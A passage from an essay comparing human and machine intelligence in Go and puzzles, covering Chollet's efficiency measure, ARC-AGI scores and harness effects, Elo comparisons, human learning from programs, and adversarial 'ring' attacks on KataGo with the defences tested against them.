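|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Learner B, with more built in | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Learner C, like A but has to see everything twice | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

A gets four times B's score, although a test of skill would show no difference between them.

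As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate a real system's exact score, because the score depends on K. Chollet presents the formula as a guide for designing tests and doesn't claim it is the one true definition. For practical comparisons, he recommends choosing tasks that both systems can learn, fixing a level of skill that both can reach, and making sure they start with similar knowledge. The more intelligent system is then the one that reaches that level with less experience. A match like the one in Seoul meets only the first of these conditions. Chollet writes that "comparing maximum realized skill does not constitute an intelligence comparison".

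### Who learned Go more efficiently?

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) estimates that Lee had played around 50,000 games in his life. This is a guess, and it leaves out games that he studied without playing. Lee was 33 at the time of the match, so if he started at five, he would have needed to play about five games a day for 28 years to reach that total, and the true number may well be lower.

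AlphaGo Zero's first run took 4.9 million games, about 98 times Lee's total. That ratio overstates the difference a little, because the program finished far above Lee's level. Halfway through the run, after perhaps 2.5 million games, or 50 times Lee's total, it overtook the version that had beaten him. If Lee studied as many games as he played, the ratio falls to 25. On any of these figures, Lee needed much less practice. The original AlphaGo needed more games than AlphaGo Zero, at least 100 million by the same paper's estimate, as well as 160,000 games between human experts.

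In calendar time the result is reversed, since AlphaGo Zero took about three days. But it used many processors at once, and it seems fair to count the hours of each. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's superhuman program, after 19 days on about 27 graphics processors, or roughly 12,300 processor-hours. If each of Lee's games took an hour, he practised for about 50,000 hours.

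Neither humans nor KataGo clearly use less energy to learn Go. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours over 50,000 hours of play. The whole body uses about 100 watts, or 5,000 kilowatt-hours over the same period. KataGo's processors draw up to 300 watts each, so its training run used at most about 3,700 kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment.

| What we count | Person | Program | Who needed less |
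|---|---|---|---|
| Games played | 50,000 | 4.9 million (AlphaGo Zero) | Person |
| Calendar time | 28 years | 3 days (AlphaGo Zero) | Program |
| Hours of practice or processor time | 50,000 | 12,300 (KataGo) | Program |
| Energy, in kilowatt-hours | 1,000 (brain) or 5,000 (body) | 3,700 (KataGo) | Depends on whether the body counts |

The entries for the person are rough, and those for the programs depend on when each program was built. KataGo used about a fiftieth of the computation that ELF OpenGo did, and the KataGo paper concludes that self-play could still be made much more efficient. A large gap in efficiency between people and one program is therefore weak evidence of a lasting gap between people and machines.

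Chollet measures experience by information, which could give a different ratio from any of these. Many of AlphaGo Zero's games must have repeated things it already knew. Lee had teachers, and a teacher can explain in a minute how a ladder works, while AlphaGo Zero had to discover ladders through self-play. Counting games leaves out this knowledge passed down by other players, but Chollet's formula would count it as experience. The person's advantage in information is therefore probably smaller than 98 to 1, though nobody has measured it.

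Some researchers argue that what people inherit from evolution amounts to an immense period of training before birth, so comparing how fast people and neural networks learn is meaningless. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* accepts that people have a much richer starting point, but replies that this starting point, wherever it came from, is what lets them learn from so little data. That reply is useful to engineers who want to build a fast learner. It is less helpful for ranking learners, because Chollet's formula gives a lower score to whichever of two otherwise equal learners starts with more relevant knowledge.

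It is unclear how much inherited knowledge should count against a learner's intelligence score. Chollet thinks evolution can pass on only a small amount of information, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. Following a theory in developmental psychology, he lists basic ideas about objects, agents, small numbers and space. He doesn't count inherited ways of learning against the score, because he regards them as part of intelligence itself. But he admits that the boundary between knowledge and ways of learning is partly subjective, and that our sense of direction could fall on either side. A Go player's feeling for space on the board raises the same problem, since it lowers the player's score only if we call it knowledge.

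Even a perfect measurement would cover only one task, and both players had practised it. Success at a practised task counts for little under Chollet's definition, whether the player is a person or a program. To compare Lee with AlphaGo Zero's training method in general, we would have to give both many new tasks.

### Learning and competence

The engineer K. Eric Drexler drew a related distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). We call a child intelligent for being able to learn and an expert intelligent for being competent, and Drexler argues that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate the two. They usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then using a version that no longer learns, such as a finished Go program. Chollet reserves the word "intelligence" for learning, but with Drexler's distinction we can say which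 of the two we mean instead of choosing between them.

Ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour Chollet. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that our broad idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chen points out that children learn better than adults, so on Chollet's definition people would become less intelligent as they grew up. The formula seems to make this worse, because an adult's relevant knowledge counts as priors and lowers the score. Chollet could answer that a fair test should use tasks where adult knowledge doesn't help. Adults might still do worse than children on some of these tasks, but that would be a finding about learning and wouldn't be a reason to reject the definition.

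Chen also objects that learning curves can cross. One student may learn the first 90% of a subject quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and overtakes the first near the end. Which student learned more efficiently can therefore depend on the level of skill at which they are compared. Go may well be an example. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* observes that after a few games, a person can beat someone who has only just learned the rules. AlphaGo Zero was still playing almost at random at that stage, but it later reached a level that no person has reached with any amount of practice. A person is therefore far more efficient at reaching beginner level, but the two can't be compared on how efficiently they reach superhuman level.

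Chen argues that AI already learns far better than people because it can memorize hundreds of thousands of examples in a short time. This argument is weaker because it is about efficiency in time, whereas Chollet measures efficiency in information. A system that needs hundreds of thousands of examples may be doing badly by Chollet's measure.

A more basic objection is that an agent's results matter more than how it gained the ability to produce them. Patients want the surgeon who operates best, even if another surgeon learned faster. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the AI system Claude, in November 2026, is equally valuable no matter how much mathematics Claude had to read first. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition for a similar reason, and Chen worries that rewarding efficient learning could divert effort from systems that people need now.

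Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal, but he replies that it is a poor guide to how a system will do on tasks nobody has prepared it for. Practice on those tasks may also be slow, expensive or dangerous. Efficient learning produces better results there, so someone who cares only about results still has a reason to measure efficiency. This reply is somewhat weaker as developers train systems on more of the tasks that people care about, because a broadly trained system may rarely meet anything new enough for its efficiency to matter. Results can also be evidence of the ability Chollet has in mind. For example, solving a famous open problem must involve some generalization, because the system can't look up the answer.

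### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. They then apply the rule to a new grid and have three attempts to draw the answer exactly. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only the basic ideas about objects, agents, numbers and space that he thinks people are born with. He kept some of the puzzles secret so that neither a system nor its developers could practise on them.

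ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles of the same type. In the annual competition run by ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is by trying things. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on one setup and 70.3% on another.

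These scores show a large improvement at learning unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier version of the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Actions are a reasonable measure of experience within a game, so that version did better than a typical person on this part of Chollet's formula.

However, the number of actions doesn't measure priors. Before playing the games, the model had trained on vast amounts of human writing, and perhaps on many similar puzzles. How much of that training was relevant is unknown, so the test can't show which of the two had the higher score on the whole formula. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against the cost per task as a measure of efficiency, but a run can be cheap even if the training before it was enormous. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist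 Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the field, called the result impressive but no proof of artificial general intelligence, because nobody knows how robust the ability is outside such tests.

ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, meant to measure the ability to invent new ideas. Chollet's definition stays the same but requires new tests from time to time, because the tasks stop being unfamiliar as developers get to know them.

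The gap between 70.3% and 100% comes from the software around the model, which AI developers call its harness. On the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. On the adapted one, the software also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it gets long, so the model can build on earlier work. The difference is in memory, and the adapted setup doesn't tell the model the rules of any game. The same change made a large difference to other models:

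| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum reasoning effort) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had solved more than the first level on the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. More thinking can partly make up for the lack of memory. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, while on the adapted setup it was above 98% at both effort levels.

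The three models in the table rank in the same order on both setups, but GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Argon shrinks from 20.5 points to 2.5. Comparing Gemini's adapted score with Astra's standard one would wrongly put Gemini ahead. Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, notes that the same model's reported scores can differ several-fold between harnesses, and recommends recording the harness as part of the system, with its own version number.

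The standard setup is fairer for comparing models from different companies because it treats them alike. The adapted one is fairer when models are compared with people, since a person doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. A human tester who could keep only a few notes would rely on them much as Otto relies on his notebook.

Neither score measures the model alone, because a model can't play without software to show it the game and pass on its moves. But the adapted setup adds no knowledge of the games, so the ability to work out their rules must come largely from the model. "GPT-6.2 Astra can learn these games if it keeps its reasoning" is a conditional statement about the model, just as "sugar dissolves if it is in water" is a conditional statement about sugar.

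A good harness can also help a weaker model a lot. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that used a freely available model running for nine hours on a single graphics processor. The agents tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code to files they could consult later. They scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, although the two results come from different test conditions. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

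## How much of a Go player's strength comes from tools and thinking time

Like GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a Go program consists of a neural network and the software around it, but the software makes a much bigger difference in Go. Silver and colleagues measured its effect in Go in 2017 by entering AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament twice, once with its tree search and once without.

### The AlphaGo Zero tournament

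The tournament included the AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, AlphaGo Master and two earlier versions, which the paper calls AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Fan after the players they beat. Each program had five seconds per move. The raw network is AlphaGo Zero's neural network without any search, and it plays the move it gives the highest probability.

| Player | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
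| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| Raw network of AlphaGo Zero | Not stated | 3,055 |

A GPU is a graphics processor, and a TPU is a chip that Google designed for neural networks. Hardware can't explain the programs' ranking, since the two best programs used the fewest chips. A chart by Silver and Hassabis gives AlphaGo Fan's processors a power rating of over 40,000 watts and AlphaGo Lee's about 10,000. Fan Hui lost to a machine rated at some 2,000 times the power of his 20-watt brain. The later versions played far better on a small fraction of that power.

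Much of the progress came from better networks. Silver and colleagues isolated the effect of network design by training four networks on the same games and giving each the same search and five seconds of thinking time. Using a residual network, a newer design in which signals can skip some layers, added over 600 points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Part of the gain from merging amounts to extra thinking time, because a program that runs one network instead of two can examine more positions in five seconds.

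AlphaGo Zero's network is 2,130 Elo points weaker without search. By the Elo formula, it should win roughly one game in 10^(2130/400), or about 210,000, against the same network with search. Nobody has tested this directly. Playing 210,000 games in a row would take more than three years if the searching side spent five seconds on each of about 100 moves per game.

The 2,130-point estimate depends on the players rated between the raw network and AlphaGo Zero. The raw network is 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Fan is 595 below AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Lee is 1,119 below Master, and Master is 327 below AlphaGo Zero. With a gap of 1,119 points, AlphaGo Lee would be expected to beat Master about once in 630 games. Measuring such a small chance accurately would take a great many games, so the estimate is rough, though the difference is very large.

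The smaller gap between Master and AlphaGo Zero is easier to check. At that gap, AlphaGo Zero should score 87% against Master, and it won 89 of 100 games in a separate match. That match used the Seoul time limits, which allow each side more than a minute per move instead of five seconds. The extra time presumably made both programs stronger, but AlphaGo Zero was still the stronger of the two, and the gap did not clearly change.

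### Comparing the programs with human ratings

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, compares these numbers with the ratings of human players to show how much better the programs are. He notes that no person has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero's is 5,185, and concludes that humans would lose every match.

He is probably right about the matches, but the two numbers come from different pools. Silver and colleagues fixed AlphaGo Fan and three older programs at their ratings from the original AlphaGo paper, and rated the others mostly from games between programs. Only the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol connect the two pools, and they involved the two weakest versions of AlphaGo.

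The two scales agree well near this link. *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT* rates Lee Sedol at about 3,500. AlphaGo Lee's rating is 239 points higher, almost exactly the gap a 4–1 score implies.

At higher ratings, there is little evidence linking the human and program scales. Master's 60 straight wins against professionals give only a lower limit on the gap in strength. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row about 5% of the time, so the true gap was probably at least 500 points. But we can hardly tell from the streak whether the gap was 1,000 points or 2,000, since either would usually produce 60 wins. We can be confident that AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than any human, but not that it was 1,285 points stronger than the best of them.

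### Would a professional beat the raw network?

With search, AlphaGo Zero was too strong for any professional in 2017, but its raw network alone probably was not. The raw network was rated 3,055. Lee, rated 3,500, would have a 93% chance of beating it, and Ke Jie, the top player at the time, rated 3,670, would have a 97% chance.

These chances combine the two scales, but in the range where they agree best. Comparing the raw network and Lee Sedol through a common opponent, AlphaGo Lee, avoids human rating lists. The raw network should beat AlphaGo Lee about once in 52 games, while Lee Sedol beat it once in five. Five games is a small sample, and a player with the raw network's chances would win at least one of them about 9% of the time. Still, both comparisons favour the professional. Removing the search in 2017 therefore probably produced a rank reversal, although nobody played a match to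 test this.

Top professionals may no longer be able to beat the best raw networks, which play without search. The earlier raw network would have matched Ke Jie if it had been about 600 points stronger, and a single design change had already added that much to the version with search. Developers have had nine more years to improve their networks since then.

The comparison is also uneven, because the network has to move at first sight while the professional may spend hours reading ahead, which is a human form of search. The network might well win if the professional also had to move at first sight. Very fast games come close to this, though a strong player can read out a short sequence even in a few seconds. So the likely reversal in 2017 shows only that Lee's intuition and reading together were probably better than the network's intuition alone, not that his intuition was better.

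### Search as a tool or as part of the player

This was a rank reversal only if AlphaGo Zero is the network alone and the search is a tool it uses. Removing the search then changes the conditions under which the same agent plays. If the search is part of AlphaGo Zero, the raw network is a different, weaker player, and Lee could beat it without outranking AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo's search looks like a tool because engineers can detach it from the neural network. DeepMind put different networks into the same search during development, and older programs such as Pachi searched without a network like AlphaGo's. A calculator can be detached from its user in the same way, and someone who can do long division only with a calculator arguably can't do long division.

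However, the search is detachable more because of how engineers built the program than because of what the search does in a game. Looking ahead is a central part of playing Go. When Lee did it in his head, everyone counted it as his own play, so by Clark and Chalmers's principle we should count AlphaGo Zero's search as its own too. The network also learned from the search in training, so even the raw network's quick choices depend partly on millions of earlier searches. A professional's intuition probably comes partly from years of reading ahead, in a similar way.

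It therefore seems better to treat the search as part of the player and the time allowed for it as a condition of the game. Someone who disagrees can still compare players fairly if they treat both sides alike. If AlphaGo Zero's rating should exclude the contribution of its search, Lee's should exclude what he gained by reading ahead, and no rating list for humans measures strength without reading ahead.

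### Clocks and handicap stones

Professional ratings depend on rules about time and tools. Tournaments ban players from consulting programs, books or other people during a game, and from trying out moves on a spare board. A player's rating therefore reflects memory, judgement and the ability to read ahead under a time limit, and doesn't show how well the same person could play with a week and a computer.

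When people play programs, organizers can adjust the conditions until the contest is close. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo had two handicap stones in each of his three games against KataGo. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin thought. In the second game, which lasted about 290 moves, KataGo could have used at most about 50 minutes.

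Shin resigned the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. That win made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). He won the third by 11.5 points, as the Korean daily 전자신문 reported, and took the series 2–1.

羊城晚报 estimates that two handicap stones are worth about 17 points at the start, so KataGo regained more than 17 points in the first game, about 12.5 in the second and about 5.5 in the third. The margins are an imperfect measure because Shin was trying to protect his lead. In the second game he chose a long standard opening sequence that left KataGo less open board on which to catch up.

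The opponent's reputation also affects how people play. When KataGo starts a fight or leaves a weak group alone, the human player can be almost certain that it has a good continuation. 羊城晚报 argues that this leaves top players little choice but to avoid fights and protect the lead their handicap gave them. A human rival making the same moves might be bluffing, so Shin could try to punish them.

Three games are too few to establish the right handicap. If Shin had a 25% chance of winning each game with two stones, he would still win at least two of the three about 16% of the time. But the series suggests that the gap between him and KataGo is closer to two stones than to five, at least under these time limits.

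A gap of two stones seems much smaller than the one the ratings suggest. The original AlphaGo paper estimates 230 points per stone for amateurs, which would make two stones worth about 460 points. Human rating lists and DeepMind's scale put AlphaGo Zero nearly 1,300 points above the best people. Some disagreement is expected because KataGo is a different program and the two scales aren't fully comparable. The same lead on the board is also probably worth more rating points among stronger players, because they make fewer mistakes and rarely lose a lead.

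A handicap measures roughly how many points one player gains on the other over a game, while a rating measures how reliably that advantage leads to a win. On a board with 361 intersections, a player who gains 17 points on an opponent in most games will win nearly every even game. The best human can therefore be about two stones weaker than KataGo and still have no chance against it in an even game.

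### People who play with engines

Some chess tournaments have let players use programs during games. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any kind of help. They finished ahead of grandmasters who had their own chess programs. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in managing their machines.

This is a clearer rank reversal than the one involving AlphaGo Zero's raw network. The grandmasters would have beaten the amateurs easily without computers, but the amateurs did better with them, presumably because the task now rewarded knowing when to trust an engine and which positions to examine further. This was only one tournament, and the entrants did not have identical computers, but it shows that a ranking by unaided skill can fail to predict who will do best with powerful tools.

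Teams of a human and a chess engine worked well at one stage of the engines' development. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, note that by the early 2000s top players said they could no longer outplay the best engines on a standard PC. But the engines still had weaknesses that a person could spot. A human partner improves the team's moves only by overruling the engine, and this helps only if it fixes more mistakes than it introduces.

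Suppose an engine makes ten mistakes in 100 moves (the numbers here are invented). Its human partner overrules it five times, correcting three mistakes and spoiling two good moves, so the team makes nine mistakes instead of ten. If a newer engine makes only one mistake in 100 moves and the partner still overrules it five times, the partner can correct at most one mistake and will spoil at least four good moves. Engines have improved greatly since 2005, so in an ordinary game of chess a human partner now probably adds little or nothing. The same is likely true in Go, where even Shin needed a two-stone start against KataGo.

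### How professionals play since AlphaGo

Studying with programs can also help players who can't use them during a game. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes how, before AlphaGo, professionals learned new strategies by reviewing top players' tournament games and discussing them with other people. Today they have programs for this, which Beheim writes have become ubiquitous in serious study. After his defeat, Lee said, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more."

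To find out whether professionals' play has improved, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work had found the most learning from AI. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human one. The researchers then scored the human move as

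quality = 100% − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the human move)

For example, if KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the human's move gives 49%, the human's move scores 97%. The average quality of human moves changed little in the 66 years up to 2016 and then rose sharply.

Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. After 2016 these moves began to come earlier, even though they should come later as the record of past games grows. The table shows the change in move quality, in percentage points of winning chance, adjusted for player and move number.

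| | First new move of a game | All other moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman AI | −0.61 | 0 (baseline) |
| After superhuman AI | +0.50 | +0.60 |

New moves used to lower a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. The difference is now about 0.1 points. A gain of 0.6 points a move over a player's 30 moves in the first 60 would add up to about 18 points against an opponent who hasn't improved. This figure is rough, because winning chances don't simply add up and KataGo's estimates are based on much more accurate play than humans manage.

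Memorizing the programs' moves probably explains some of the players' improvement, especially in the opening, but it can't explain all of it. About 40% of the human moves in the data matched KataGo's choice, and when Shin and colleagues removed these, the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, by which point 99% of games had already diverged from all earlier sequences. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if people had already seen them.

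A more awkward problem with using KataGo to judge moves is that professionals who study with programs like it may learn to play the moves it rates highly, including mistaken ones, and would get good scores for them. The problem is limited because KataGo is much stronger than these players, so the moves it rates highly are usually good. Human ratings could not settle whether professionals have improved, because the ratings would stay the same if every professional improved equally.

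Two other studies that Bilalić and colleagues summarize make it much more likely that AI caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of play in Go stayed roughly level until a free program based on deep learning appeared in 2017. Quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players gaining the most. The other study found that Korean players who had no access to such programs while in the army didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

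A tool can make a player stronger in games where the player can't use it. The professionals who trained with AI play better even in tournaments that ban it, whereas the amateurs who won the 2005 chess tournament would have lost most of their strength without their computers. Someone who thinks intelligence belongs to the agent can say that the professionals keep what they learned, while someone who emphasizes context can point out that the army players lacked only access to a program.

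AI has changed how games begin less than one might expect. Beheim studied 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024, using mainly the first two moves. Opening patterns shifted sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. The shift brought no new families of openings comparable to those of the early twentieth century. This doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues, because players can begin in a familiar way and still try something new on move eight. The first two moves leave little room for novelty. After allowing for the symmetry of the board, the eight most common opening pairs account for 90% of the games.

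Human play has also moved closer to the programs'. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes how a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of human games. The program's choices matched the human moves more often over time, and much more often from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. Before then people had no such program to copy, so they had apparently been finding some of the same good moves by themselves.

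Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players from 1985 to 2021 and found mostly steady improvement, without a sudden jump like the one in Go. The youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, as powerful PCs and the internet spread, but newer neural-network engines had no significant effect on the best players. One likely reason is that chess players had trained with gradually improving computers for decades. Go programs went from weaker than professionals to much stronger within about two years, so Go players suddenly had far more to learn from them.

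Some of what the programs have found may still be missing from human play. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* distinguishes knowledge shared by people and machines from knowledge found only in machines, and gives move 37 as an example of the latter. The paper aims to find such ideas inside AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, and teach them to people. If this works, players could learn a program's ideas directly instead of inferring them from its moves.

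## Whether Go programs stay ahead against unusual opponents and changed rules

A person can also learn from one program how to beat others. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player and AI researcher, studied the games of a computer opponent built to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. Playing without help, Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, the strongest on the KGS server at the time. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, although a professional who received nine would beat practically anyone. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo received two stones from KataGo when he won his series in 2026.

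*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave, Pelrine and colleagues, 2023) reports these games and explains how the team trained the computer opponent. They first posted the work in 2022.

### Training an opponent against one program

In ordinary self-play, a program learns from both sides of each game. Wang and colleagues trained their program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own turns. When its tree search looked ahead, it took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own neural network instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. The researchers could run that network on any position, as anyone with a copy of KataGo can, but they didn't use its internal settings.

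The adversary started from random settings and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. It moved on to a stronger version each time it won more than half its games. After reaching the strongest version, it faced the same network with more and more search, measured in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before it moves.

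The first adversary won by a trick with passing. The researchers changed KataGo's code to block the trick, repeated the training and got a second adversary with a quite different method, which also worked against the unchanged program:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
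| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with about 128 visits or more. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

### A ring of stones

The adversary wins by capturing one very large group. Pelrine used the same plan:

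1. Build a small group that looks dead and let KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up in a ring.
2. Slowly surround the ring from the outside while KataGo plays elsewhere.
3. Make sure of capturing the whole ring before KataGo defends it.

In one game the team analysed, the adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often only one move before it.

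The shape itself seems to cause the error. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. The change affects the score by at most one point and leaves the best next moves the same, yet many versions of KataGo's network evaluate the two positions completely differently.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested a reason in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about these results. He thinks large rings that aren't already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. Judging them correctly would probably require a more complicated method that takes up more of the network's capacity, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn one. He expects the network to have no trouble with small rings around a single empty point, which are extremely common.

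More search helps KataGo, but only up to a point. The team tested ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But those positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary. The final version, which had trained against KataGo with more search, set traps that took longer to play out. In five positions from games this version won against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

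### Beating the champion and losing to beginners

A novice on the team beat the adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The team also let the public play against it on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

No single Elo rating can describe the adversary. Wang and colleagues rated KataGo with 512 visits at about 4,500 on a scale where the best human had 3,845. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which is stronger still, and this would place it above 5,100. At that rating it should lose to the best human about once in 1,600 games and practically never to a novice. Its results on KGS put it thousands of points lower. Both ratings follow correctly from the games used to calculate them, and they differ because the opponents differ, as expected from Hamilton and colleagues' theorem.

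The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary. Giving each player a single rating can't represent this cycle. An earlier theory held that such cycles should become rarer as players of games like Go get stronger. This cycle includes a program stronger than any human, though the adversary is weak.

KataGo would beat the novice in every game, but the novice does better against the adversary. Ordinary ratings don't show this reversal because it depends on positions that, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), are rare in human games but easy to produce on purpose.

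The adversary was at a disadvantage against people because its search used KataGo's network to predict their moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that predicting its opponents' moves more accurately would have helped much, since the adversary's method often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

### Attempts to close the gap

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began playing 0.08% of its training games from positions with large rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network used 4,096 visits.

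Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, each against newly trained adversaries.

The first defense came from KataGo's developers, who had continued the special training and added new positions as players found them. A new adversary still won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The adversary used the same kind of attack with a larger, more oblong ring.

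As another defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, repeating this over nine rounds. The final program could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The training also seems to have made the program worse at ordinary Go, since it lost 66% of its games against the unprotected network it started from. It did far better than that network against the original adversary, however, so which program is better depends on the opponent.

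The remaining defence was to change the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it matched the best humans at 32,768 visits. But a specially trained adversary, again using rings, won 78% of games against it even when the program used 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. The cause may be self-play, in which a program trains only against copies of itself, or something more general about how neural networks learn.

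*ResTNet* (2024) combines the two designs in one network and reports a large drop in the attack's success rate, from about 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust but still vulnerable.

All three of Tseng and colleagues' defences made attacks take more computation, but the adversary that won 56% of its games still used only about 9% as much as the program it beat. KataGo has kept training since then, so the gap may be smaller now, but there seems to be no published test of its 2026 networks against a newly trained adversary.

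Shin doesn't appear to have used the attack, so his series doesn't settle this. KataGo improved its position even in the games he won, whereas capturing a ring of its stones would normally have produced a large swing in his favor. In the second game he played a long opening sequence that 羊城晚报 identifies as Mi's "flying dagger". Older programs were known to misplay it, but developers had already worked on that weakness.

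### From KataGo to AlphaGo

Nobody outside DeepMind can run AlphaGo, so outsiders can only infer from its similar design that these results apply to it. Other programs of the same family share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These scores are low, but a beginner should never win. People have also used rings to beat both programs and FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent.

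The inference is stronger for AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play, than for the version that played Lee Sedol. That version also learned from human games and used rollouts, and either might have changed its weaknesses. An attack on a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, provides more direct evidence. The replica ran on DeepMind's original code. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games when the replica had no search and 65% when it had 800 visits. They place the replica's strength at 800 visits somewhere between the world's top 300 and slightly above the best human.

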